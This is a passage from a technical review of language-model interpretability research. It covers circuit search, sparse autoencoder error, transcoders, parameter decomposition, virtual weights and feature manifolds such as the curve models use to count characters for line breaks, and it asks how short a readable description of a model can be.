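Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people always had different genders in the examples used for the search, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the first person's gender or from the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it must have relied heavily on the first person's gender. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

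Some of the circuits also benefited from normalization, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Removing most of the nodes makes the activations smaller, so the final normalization amplifies the contributions of the remaining nodes. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

These experiments mostly set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but ones with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The results are evidence against the search procedure, but not necessarily against training sparse models. They also show that searching for the best combination of small size and low loss can produce a circuit that doesn't reflect how the actual model works.

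### The error that autoencoders leave

A sparse autoencoder is meant to describe all of a model's activations at some layer with a single dictionary of directions, rather than find a circuit for each task. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that when an autoencoder with 16 million directions replaced GPT-4's activations at just one layer, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

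One explanation for the missing 90% is that the dictionary was still too small. Rare facts may need their own directions, and earlier work found that autoencoders learn directions for things such as chemical elements and cities roughly in order of frequency. If size is the problem, larger dictionaries should gradually remove the error.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and tested how it depends on dictionary size in two of them, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. If x is an activation vector and SAE(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the error is

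e(x) = x − SAE(x)

They fitted a matrix B so that Bx approximates the error e(x) as closely as possible. This divides the error into a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear part, e(x) − Bx. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. An error that came from many unrelated rare items should be hard to predict with a single matrix. A linear formula could also predict 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The same tokens tended to have large errors with small and large dictionaries.

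As dictionaries grew, the linear part shrank, presumably because the autoencoder was learning directions it had lacked. When the number of active directions per token did not change, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers and fell slightly in other layers. Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its directions were somewhat harder to interpret. The difference is small, but it fits their hypothesis that the nonlinear part contains fewer directions not yet learned.

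Restoring either part of the error lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. A better procedure for choosing directions from the same dictionary reduced the total error by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the trend for middle layers continues, no dictionary of this kind will reproduce the model exactly without using more directions per token, though a different kind might do better.

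The dictionaries are also large compared with the models they describe. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in this study, has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation vector. Dictionaries of 131,072 directions, one for each layer, would together contain about 20 billion numbers, roughly twice as many as the model has parameters. They would describe only what the model represents at each layer, leaving out how one layer's activations produce the next layer's.

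### Replacements that compute something else

A transcoder describes the computation of an MLP layer. It is trained to predict the layer's output from its input using a few active features, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

A rebuilt model could match the original's loss perfectly and still work differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a small artificial network that computes logical functions and whose correct circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that had the same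 output.

A replacement can match a model's loss on familiar cases and still misrepresent how much the model relies on general rules rather than stored content. For example, a model might work out who someone's mentor is and then who the mentor's crush is, using one general procedure for each step. A replacement could instead store the final answer for each starting person. Anyone who read that replacement as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that the model had memorized the answers.

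### Splitting the weights themselves

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoids some of these problems by decomposing a model's own weights instead of training a substitute for its layers. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v_c, multiplies u_c by that number and adds the result to the matrix's output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

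A separate neural network estimates the causal importance g_c of each subcomponent at every position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that the model's output should stay the same whether or not the subcomponent is present. To test this, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can take any strength, and one with an importance of 0.3 can take any strength from 0.3 to 1. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at a time and in which the masked model still gives nearly the same predictions as the original.

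The choice of r_c makes the test demanding. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of "Warsaw" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together could label both as unimportant. Removing just one would expose the mistake. Training therefore uses both random values of r_c and adversarial ones, which an optimizer selects to do as much damage as possible. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested the same remedy in a comment on Drori's post, because a search that removes many nodes at once can exploit such cancellations.

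The stricter test also rules out decompositions that replace the model's rules with a lookup table. Without it, someone could create a separate component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and label all the others unimportant there. This decomposition would match the model perfectly on the training data, even if the model actually used a short rule. It fails the stricter test because the components labeled unimportant can also be switched on, and they interfere with the output.

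The method does not seem to use more subcomponents just because more are available. When the researchers made eight times as many available, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in line with the size of their dictionaries.

### What the decomposed model recovers

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which contain about 28 million weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were live, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 of these live subcomponents, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

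Many of the live subcomponents have recognizable roles. One is active on the word "it", and another on forms of "to be". Two others are active at nearly every position and together direct attention to the most recent tokens across several attention heads. In a test where a language model had to find the one example that didn't belong with the rest of a subcomponent's examples, the subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers ignored very small importance values.

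The original model has a loss of 2.71 nats per token. The table shows results for the model rebuilt without the remainder Δ. "Compute recovered" is the percentage of the original training run after which the original model had the same loss as the rebuilt one. The last column uses uniform guessing as the baseline.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Compute recovered | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
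| All | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% | 97.0% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 96.5% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The first row mainly tests whether the subcomponents add up to the original weights, which doesn't require understanding what they do. The third row is closer to a test of the explanation, because it keeps only the subcomponents that the method identifies as necessary at each position. With those 205 subcomponents, the model has the same loss as it did after about 12% of its training.

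The second and third rows differ only in how they treat the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Switching these off completely raises the loss by 0.10 nats compared with leaving them at random strengths, so together they contribute to the predictions, though each may matter very little.

These scores look similar to the 10% for GPT-4, but the comparison is rough. The GPT-4 experiment replaced only a single layer, and the small model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or 780 per parameter, which is far more than usual for its size. Its loss was therefore probably falling very slowly near the end of training, so even the gap of 0.01 nats in the first row is equivalent to losing 17.6% of the compute. The researchers also note that their method could easily get almost perfect scores in the rows that keep only important subcomponents if they optimized for those scores directly. They chose not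 to because a decomposition can score well without reflecting how the model works.

Adversarial masks gave much worse results. An optimizer looked for the most damaging strengths for the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked and original models' predictions:

| Optimization steps | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
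| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the divergence is measured in the usual direction, a model that guessed uniformly would score at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents makes the model far worse than uniform guessing.

It is unclear how much this matters. In a network with many overlapping circuits, each inactive circuit adds a little random interference, and most of it normally cancels out. An optimizer can keep the interference that pushes in one direction and remove the rest, which would break even a correct decomposition. The researchers therefore don't demand complete robustness. To limit the problem, they make the optimizer use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts. They propose asking whether anyone studying or editing the model would ever remove a damaging combination by accident, but they don't have a precise standard.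 They expect that much greater robustness is possible.

### How long the description is

A single prediction has a fairly short description in terms of subcomponents. A subcomponent of an attention matrix takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers to describe, and a subcomponent of an MLP matrix takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 205 subcomponents at an average position therefore contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, equal to 1% to 3% of the number of weights that the method decomposed.

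Other positions use other subcomponents, so a description of the whole model has to include all 9,972 live ones. These contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to attention matrices, while the original matrices contain 28 million. According to the published counts, the second layer has 386 live subcomponents in attention and 462 in the MLP. Together they contain 2.4 million numbers, about a third of the layer's 7.1 million weights, but this layer has by far the fewest live subcomponents. If the other layers have the same mix of attention and MLP subcomponents, the total for the model is 27.8 million numbers, almost exactly as many as in the original matrices.

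So the decomposition makes the model easier to read but not much shorter, if at all. This count also leaves out the network that estimates causal importance, which has about 540 million parameters based on its published dimensions, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to explain. Adding all of these to the description would be unfair, since the subcomponents can run without the network and researchers could in principle find the important ones by testing them directly. But predicting which 205 subcomponents a new text will use requires either the network or a shorter account of what it has learned.

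The number of parameters is only a proxy for the complexity of a computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that it has no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and that its diagrams show which parts influence each other but not the functions that connect them. A complete account of those functions could be longer than the list of parts, or shorter if many subcomponents followed one pattern.

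The decomposition also omits the table of token vectors, which contains about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters, so it does not explain anything the model stores there.

### Reading a small model as a table

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to interpret a whole model directly from its weights. They used a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and replaced its MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder. They then multiplied the weight matrices together to get a number, which they call a virtual weight, for every connection between two interpretable elements, such as the effect of the input token "IN" on the probability of the output token "E".

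The input can be any of 4,096 tokens or 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible starting points. The number of virtual weights follows from the number of possible pairs:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output token, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output token | 16.8 million |
| Input to output token, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
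| Input to feature, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Which inputs attend to which, in four attention heads | 104.9 million |

The total is 331 million, more than 100 times as many numbers as the original model has.

These numbers can't all vary independently. The 21 million direct connections to output tokens all pass through activation vectors with 256 dimensions and depend on only about 2.1 million trained parameters, so strengthening one connection changes others. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it has no use or makes predictions worse. For example, the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the probability of "utions", although that token never follows "IN" in the training data.

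To find such weights, they measured how the loss changes when a weight is removed. For a weight that affects the score of only one output token j, the change at a single position is

Δℓ = ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−z))) + z × [j is the correct token]

where p_j is the probability of token j, z is what the weight adds to its score, and the bracket equals 1 if j is correct and 0 otherwise. If p_j is 1% and z is 2, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.99 nats when j is correct and lowers it by 0.009 nats when it isn't. Under these conditions, the weight is useful if j is the correct token more than 0.43% of the time. The average of Δℓ over a large amount of text is the weight's helpfulness.

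Computing helpfulness for every weight would take too long. Turner and colleagues therefore also used a cheaper measure, effectiveness, which estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions for better or worse. They removed the least effective weights first:

| Share removed | Weights left | Compared with the original model | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 63 times as many | 0.0001 nats |
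| 70% | 99 million | 34 times as many | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 17 times as many | 0.070 nats |

The original model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing. Removing 85% of the virtual weights increased the loss by only 1.4% of that difference, but the remaining 50 million weights are still far too many to read. Removing 99%, which left about as many weights as the original model has, made the predictions much worse.

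The rise in loss also excludes the transcoder's errors, because at every position the researchers add back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to predict. This lets them study the virtual weights separately, but the table therefore doesn't show how well a model made only of readable parts would predict text.

Helpfulness is much more concentrated than the pruning results might suggest. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, but 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the positive total. In the full set, that share would be about 8 million weights, still nearly three times the size of the original model. Reaching 99% of the positive total would take 13.6% of the weights, or 45 million.

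The researchers removed one weight at a time, so these percentages are not shares of the improvement in loss. Scaling up the sample's positive and negative effects to all the virtual weights gives a net total of about 5.7 nats, but the full model improves on uniform guessing by only 4.94 nats. Part of the difference could be chance, since a few very helpful weights dominate the sample. Weights that depend on each other could also contribute, because the same improvement would be counted more than once.

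### Why a large remainder need not be memorized

A method can describe a general rule badly, so neither the millions of helpful weights nor the loss that a decomposition fails to recover is a reliable measure of what a model has memorized.

Some of the missing loss in the 67-million-parameter model may well come from rare facts. If a subcomponent is needed only once in two million tokens, its average importance is at most one in two million, below the threshold for counting it as live. In a forum comment about research on cross-layer transcoders, Georg Lange mentions a related finding that these transcoders fail on memorized sequences. He had expected those to be the simplest case and had no explanation. Training may allocate a transcoder's limited number of features to more common patterns.

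Much of the autoencoder error that Engels and colleagues studied could be predicted from the activations with a single matrix, so it doesn't look like a collection of unrelated facts. The nonlinear part also didn't behave like rare features that a larger dictionary would gradually learn. To tell whether the missing loss comes from memorized facts or general rules, researchers would need to measure it on different kinds of token, such as names that depend on a stored fact and verbs that depend on agreement. Apparently none of these studies reports such a breakdown.

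The number of helpful virtual weights can also be misleading because a single rule may account for many of them. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words, another 1,000 begin new words, and the model has learned that any token in the second group can follow any token in the first. In a table of token pairs, this rule takes up a million entries, each of which may lower the loss, so a researcher counting helpful entries could mistake one rule for a million separate associations. Describing the rule in terms of groups takes only 2,000 labels to assign the tokens to groups and one connection between the groups.

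Turner and colleagues likewise think that the number of remaining weights in their results reflects their choice of units more than whether the model has a sparse description. They suggest that languages or parts of speech might work better as units than individual tokens. They also note that several of their transcoder's features respond to more than one kind of thing, as the attention heads probably do.

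The original weights describe the model exactly in 2.9 million numbers, but nobody has found a description of similar length whose parts a person can read. Better units might make one possible if most of the helpful weights come from rules that apply to whole groups of tokens. Regrouping the tokens would shorten the description much less if most of those weights instead record separate associations, such as which syllables make up particular names.

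## Whether manifolds shorten the description of most of what a model computes

Grouping tokens is one way to get units larger than single weights or features. Another is to look for feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in activation space that a model uses to represent a continuous variable. For a count from 1 to 150, one description of the curve can replace separate descriptions of the 150 values. If most of a language model's computation had this form, a readable description might be far shorter than the lists of parts that current methods produce.

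### Counting characters on a curve

The most detailed example concerns line breaks. Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a fixed maximum line width. To predict where such a line ends, a model must compute how many characters the line already has, what the maximum width is and whether the next word will fit. It receives only token numbers, which don't show how long each token is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

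In one of their examples, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, and " aluminum." would add 10, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

The analysis started from a dictionary of 10 million features, similar to that of a sparse autoencoder. Ten responded to the number of characters since the last newline. Each was active over one range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. At most counts, two neighbouring features were active.

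They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Mixtures of the ten features reproduced the curve closely.

The curved shape matters for the next step, in which attention heads compare the count with the line width. A head compares two vectors by their dot product. If the model represented both numbers along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to count × width, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two match. On a circle with a period of T characters, by contrast, a count i and a width k have the dot product

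v(i) · v(k) = cos(2π(i − k)/T)

which is largest when i equals k. If the head first rotates the count by ε characters, the peak moves to i = k − ε. With T = 200, ε = 5 and a width of 50, the head responds most strongly at a count of 45. The peak is very broad, since at a count of 40 the response is still 99% of the maximum. The real curve twists through more dimensions, which makes the peak sharper.

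Gurnee and colleagues call the heads that do this "boundary heads". Each rotates the curve by a different amount. A single head would respond similarly with 5 and 17 characters left, but the sum of several heads distinguishes all the relevant distances.

Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier using such a boundary in three dimensions scored 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

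The model gets the character count by combining rough estimates from many attention heads. Heads in the first layer in effect multiply the number of tokens since the last newline by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads together account for 93% of the variance in the count (an R² of 0.93), and 11 heads from the first two layers account for 97%.

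### The complexity tax

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the corresponding subspace to zero at one early layer. This had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline. They also replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the averages for other counts. Changing only six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

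They call the cost of describing all this with separate features a "complexity tax". The features are a true description that an automated method can find, but they split one smooth variable into many pieces with many interactions. A hypothetical model with 4,096 numbers in each activation vector shows where the tax arises:

| Description of the average activations for 150 counts | Numbers needed |
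|---|---|
| A separate vector for each count | 614,400 |
| Ten features, and the strength of each at every count | 42,460 |
| A curve in six dimensions | 25,476 |

The features already provide most of the compression. Using features instead of manifolds lengthens the description of the operations more than the description of the representations. If another ten features represent the line width, and three boundary heads compare them with the ten count features, a list of the interactions has 300 entries. A geometric description can instead say that the three heads perform the same operation with different offsets.

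But the geometric description covers only part of the task. Gurnee and colleagues relied on ordinary features for the more semantic steps, such as predicting "aluminum". That prediction depends on a stored fact about element 13, and a curve for character counts does not shorten the description of that fact. They also did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are plausible.

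Exceptions also lengthen the description. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the example, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and the model became much less likely to predict a line break. In files that list changes to program code, "@@" marks a place where counting might need to restart. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect.

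According to Gurnee and colleagues, the method also takes a lot of researchers' time and is straightforward only for continuous variables that researchers already know about.

### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of open models on 1,000 web documents wrapped into lines of 150 characters. It trained linear probes, which are formulas for estimating the character count from a model's activations, and measured how well three dimensions captured the average activations at each count.

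| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | R² of the best probe | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 78.8% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |

Models other than Claude therefore have the curve too. Size alone doesn't explain which models have it, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than a Pythia model about a quarter of its size. T-Tech thinks exposure to formatted text matters more. The count is almost equally readable in the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts line breaks nearly twice as often, so representing the count well isn't enough to predict them reliably.

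In the stronger models, the curve completed one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines in the test. Part of its shape may come from principal component analysis, the method that finds the main dimensions, because it tends to turn any gradually changing sequence into waves about as long as the range studied. The probes show that the information is present, but not that the models use it.

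In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the curve. Removing the curve's three main dimensions sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random ones had little effect. They then trained two small add-ons to the model, one on the correct line breaks and the other only to move the activations closer to an ideal helix, without ever receiving the correct answers.

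| Version of the model | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |
| Original, with its helix coordinates replaced by those of either trained version | – | 12.9 |

The second add-on worked surprisingly well, which is good evidence that the helix matters. But in the last row, a cleaner helix alone barely helps, and the most accurate version has a much less regular helix than the second most accurate, so most of the improvement must come from other changes during training. Todd and colleagues could recover much of it by copying activations in a different low-dimensional subspace or from later layers. A description of only the helix would leave out most of what separates the accurate versions from the original.

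### What one manifold can contribute

If a manifold matters for a fraction f of tokens and lowers the loss by an average of d nats on each, it accounts for

f × d

nats of the average loss per token. However elegant the geometry is, its contribution can't be larger than this.

Suppose that lines in wrapped text average 18 tokens, including the newline, and that 5% of all tokens are in such text. (Both figures are made up.) A model that has learned the average frequency of newlines, but can't count, gives a newline a probability of 1/18 at every token. Each newline adds ln 18 = 2.89 nats of loss. Each of the other 17 tokens adds an extra 0.057 nats, because the model gave 1/18 of the probability to a newline. The total is 3.86 nats per line, or 0.21 nats per token.

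A model that predicted every line break perfectly would save all of this. With f = 0.05 and d = 0.21, its average loss would fall by 0.011 nats, or about 0.5% of a loss of 2 nats. The character count's real contribution would be smaller, because models make mistakes and line breaks also depend on other information.

The same mechanism may serve other purposes, which would raise f. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 70B writes a sentence with a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer track how close the model is to the target length. As in Claude, the heads compare two aligned curves, one for the current position and one for the target.

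Dunefsky and colleagues then searched 10,000 samples of the Pile and 5,000 chat conversations for other places where these heads produced a similar signal. They found it near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles, among other places. They selected interesting examples by hand, so the results show that the mechanism is versatile but not how many tokens depend on it. If the other uses together saved twice as much as line breaking does, the total in the example would still be only 0.03 nats.

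A large contribution would therefore require very many manifolds. If each saved 0.011 nats and they didn't overlap, about 90 would account for 1 nat. But contributions probably fall off quickly after the most useful ones. If the line-breaking manifold saved the most and the k-th manifold saved 1/k as much, a thousand manifolds would save 0.08 nats in total and a million would save 0.15.

Line breaking may not be the most valuable skill that uses a manifold. In the study behind the quantization model, it was one of the 400 largest gradient clusters in the smallest Pythia model, so several hundred other skills could be more common. Some of those may also use manifolds. Line breaking shows how little one well-understood manifold can contribute, but we can't work out the total for all manifolds from it.

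### Where similar inputs need similar outputs

Whether manifolds could shorten most of the description depends on how gradually the model's outputs change across the values it represents. Suppose a variable has N ordered values and specifying the right output for each takes b bits. A full list takes N × b bits. If the output changes gradually, a description can give it at only k points and interpolate between them, which takes about k × b bits. With ten features for 150 character counts, the description would be about 1/15 as long as the full list. If each output is independent of its neighbours, nearly every value needs its own point, and the manifold saves almost nothing.

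Many scalar variables meet this condition. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved structures for ages, temperatures, years and other variables in Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness along another direction. When they moved activations gradually from one value to the next, the probabilities of related outputs changed smoothly. That makes sense for a variable such as temperature, because text about 20 degrees resembles text about 21 degrees.

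But a variable can be ordered without having a tidy description. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) compares several ordered variables in Gemma 2 models. The autoencoder features for bracket nesting depth were orderly, with one for depth zero and others that peaked at particular depths. The features for number size responded erratically and formed no orderly family, even though a linear probe could read the value accurately.

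A curve hardly shortens the list of values in a cycle such as weekdays or months, because there are so few, but it can shorten the description of operations on those values much more. Todd and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B 1,074 questions of the form "What month is four months after June?" A table of the answers takes about 3,850 bits, at 3.6 bits per answer, while the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 12" takes perhaps a few dozen.

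The model represents the numbers in these questions on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which it also uses for ordinary addition. It answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions overall. Todd and colleagues suggest that the geometry is most distorted for values rare in training. A curve may therefore implement a general rule that works well only for values that are common in training.

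Hierarchies and categories compress differently, because their members share properties without lying along a smooth path. Listing 20 yes-or-no properties for each of 10,000 species takes 200,000 bits. If the properties all depend on which of 100 equally common families a species belongs to, describing the families takes 2,000 bits and recording each species' family takes about 66,000. The description shrinks by about two thirds, but nearly all of what remains is an arbitrary list of which species belongs to which family.

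*From Directions to Regions* (2026) proposes a method that suits this structure better than a single curve does. It divides a model's activation space into local regions, each with its own few directions of variation. A region could correspond to a category, and its directions to differences within that category, but the description still needs a separate entry for every region.

For arbitrary associations, no arrangement helps. If each of 10,000 people was born in one of 200 equally likely countries, independently of everything else about them, a table of their birthplaces takes

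10,000 × log₂ 200 ≈ 76,000 bits

Placing the people along a curve, sorted by country, would not save bits. The rule that converts positions into countries would be very short, since it needs only 199 boundaries, but the model would have to store each person's position at least precisely enough to identify the country. That takes log₂ 200 bits per person, or the same 76,000 bits in total.

If each person's surname narrows the options to four equally likely countries, the table needs only 2 bits per person, or 20,000 bits, plus a description of how surnames relate to countries. The saving comes from that relationship, whether the model represents it with a curve or in some other way.

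Many facts assign things to arbitrary positions along a smooth variable. Representing years on a curve is useful because people born in 1950 and 1951 share many experiences, but the model still has to store who was born when. Storing 10,000 birth years spread evenly over a century takes about 66,000 bits. Similarly, a map-like surface could let a model work out distances and time zones from cities' positions, but the model would still have to store those positions. Finding that a model represents years or places on a manifold therefore doesn't show that its knowledge of dates or geography has a short description.

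### How many features end up on manifolds

Manifolds also affect how to interpret the size of a feature dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how an autoencoder would divide its latents (the entries in its dictionary) among the features in a model's activations. The loss in their theory is the autoencoder's own training loss (reconstruction error plus a penalty for activating too much at once), not the language model's loss on text.

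If feature i is present in a fraction p_i of activations and gets n_i latents, the best autoencoder minimizes

Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ_i n_i = N

where L_i(n_i) is the average loss when that feature is present. A discrete feature needs only one latent, so additional latents always go to new, rarer features. A manifold can keep using more.

In an experiment with points on a circle, autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents covered the circle with successively shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. A large dictionary might therefore cover common manifolds more and more finely instead of finding rare features.

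To find out when this happens, suppose that frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), as in the quantization model, and that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β. The best allocation gives each feature a number of latents proportional to

i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller than α, the most common manifolds take a fixed share of the dictionary as it grows, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger finds 25 times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

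Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds crowd out rare features in real models. On artificial hollow spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, β was about 0.05, which is low enough for this to happen. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Real features also vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't crowd out rare features.

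Their estimate of α is less convincing. They infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 from two autoencoders for Gemma 2, in which the frequencies of the latents fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. But in their own formula the exponent is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative, which, taken literally, would be evidence against crowding. However, latents don't correspond one-to-one to features, so neither estimate of α is reliable.

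An autoencoder that covered a manifold very finely would also have many latents pointing in almost the same direction. In the Gemma 2 autoencoders, few latents had such a close neighbour. In one autoencoder that the researchers examined more closely, these neighbours were never active, so they weren't helping to cover a manifold. Autoencoders for an image-recognition network had many more near-duplicates, but these could just be copies of each other.

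In the line-breaking study, dictionaries of different sizes covered the character-count curve with very similar features, although some features split by line width. This suggests that larger dictionaries don't keep dividing that curve.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and checked how many features it took to reconstruct each manifold. Averaged over manifolds and autoencoders, the number was well above the manifold's dimension, because the reconstruction was spread over many partly redundant features. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. They call this spreading "dilution". It means that the number of features overstates the number of separate things a model represents, but they don't estimate by how much across a whole dictionary.

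### From a catalogue of manifolds to a share of the loss

Most known manifolds belong to variables that researchers thought of in advance. To find others, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which autoencoder features are active together. Let s_i be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. They fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

in which h_i accounts for how often each feature is active and J_ij for any direct link between two features. J_ij is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, as features for distant parts of the same curve do. Groups of strongly linked features are candidates for manifolds.

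This procedure recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also one that nobody had specified, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such searches unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, instead changed the autoencoder so that its units respond to quadratic functions of the activations. For example, x² + y² is constant on a circle around the origin, so a single unit can detect the whole circle. They report that structures with several dimensions are very common and that the quadratic units reduce reconstruction error in language models. Some of the structures contain clusters of related meanings, which fits categories better than continuous variables.

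A search for shapes can find them by accident. One safeguard is to shuffle the labels, so that each activation is paired with a random value of the variable, and measure the fit again. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025), the fit to the proposed shapes became much worse after shuffling.

The description may not need a separate entry for a shape, even if the shape is real. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that ordinary features can account for curved structure. In its example, 12 month-related features from a dictionary of about 131,000 form a geometric pattern just because of how their activations vary together, whatever directions the features have. Twelve features for 12 months are no more compact than a list. Whether the curve or the features give the shorter description depends on how many operations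 use the curve.

Apparently no study has measured how much of a language model's loss a catalogue of manifolds accounts for. To do so, researchers would have to find manifolds in every layer and replace the activations along each one with values from a short formula. Copies of the original coordinates would not test the formula because they would keep any irregularities it misses. The researchers would then measure the loss on ordinary text with all the replacements made together, because several manifolds can contribute to the same computation and their separate effects may not sum to their combined effect.

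A good baseline would set the same dimensions to the constants that increase the loss least. A second comparison could use an equal number of ordinary features. Reporting the loss separately for line breaks, dates, names and other kinds of token would show where the curves help.

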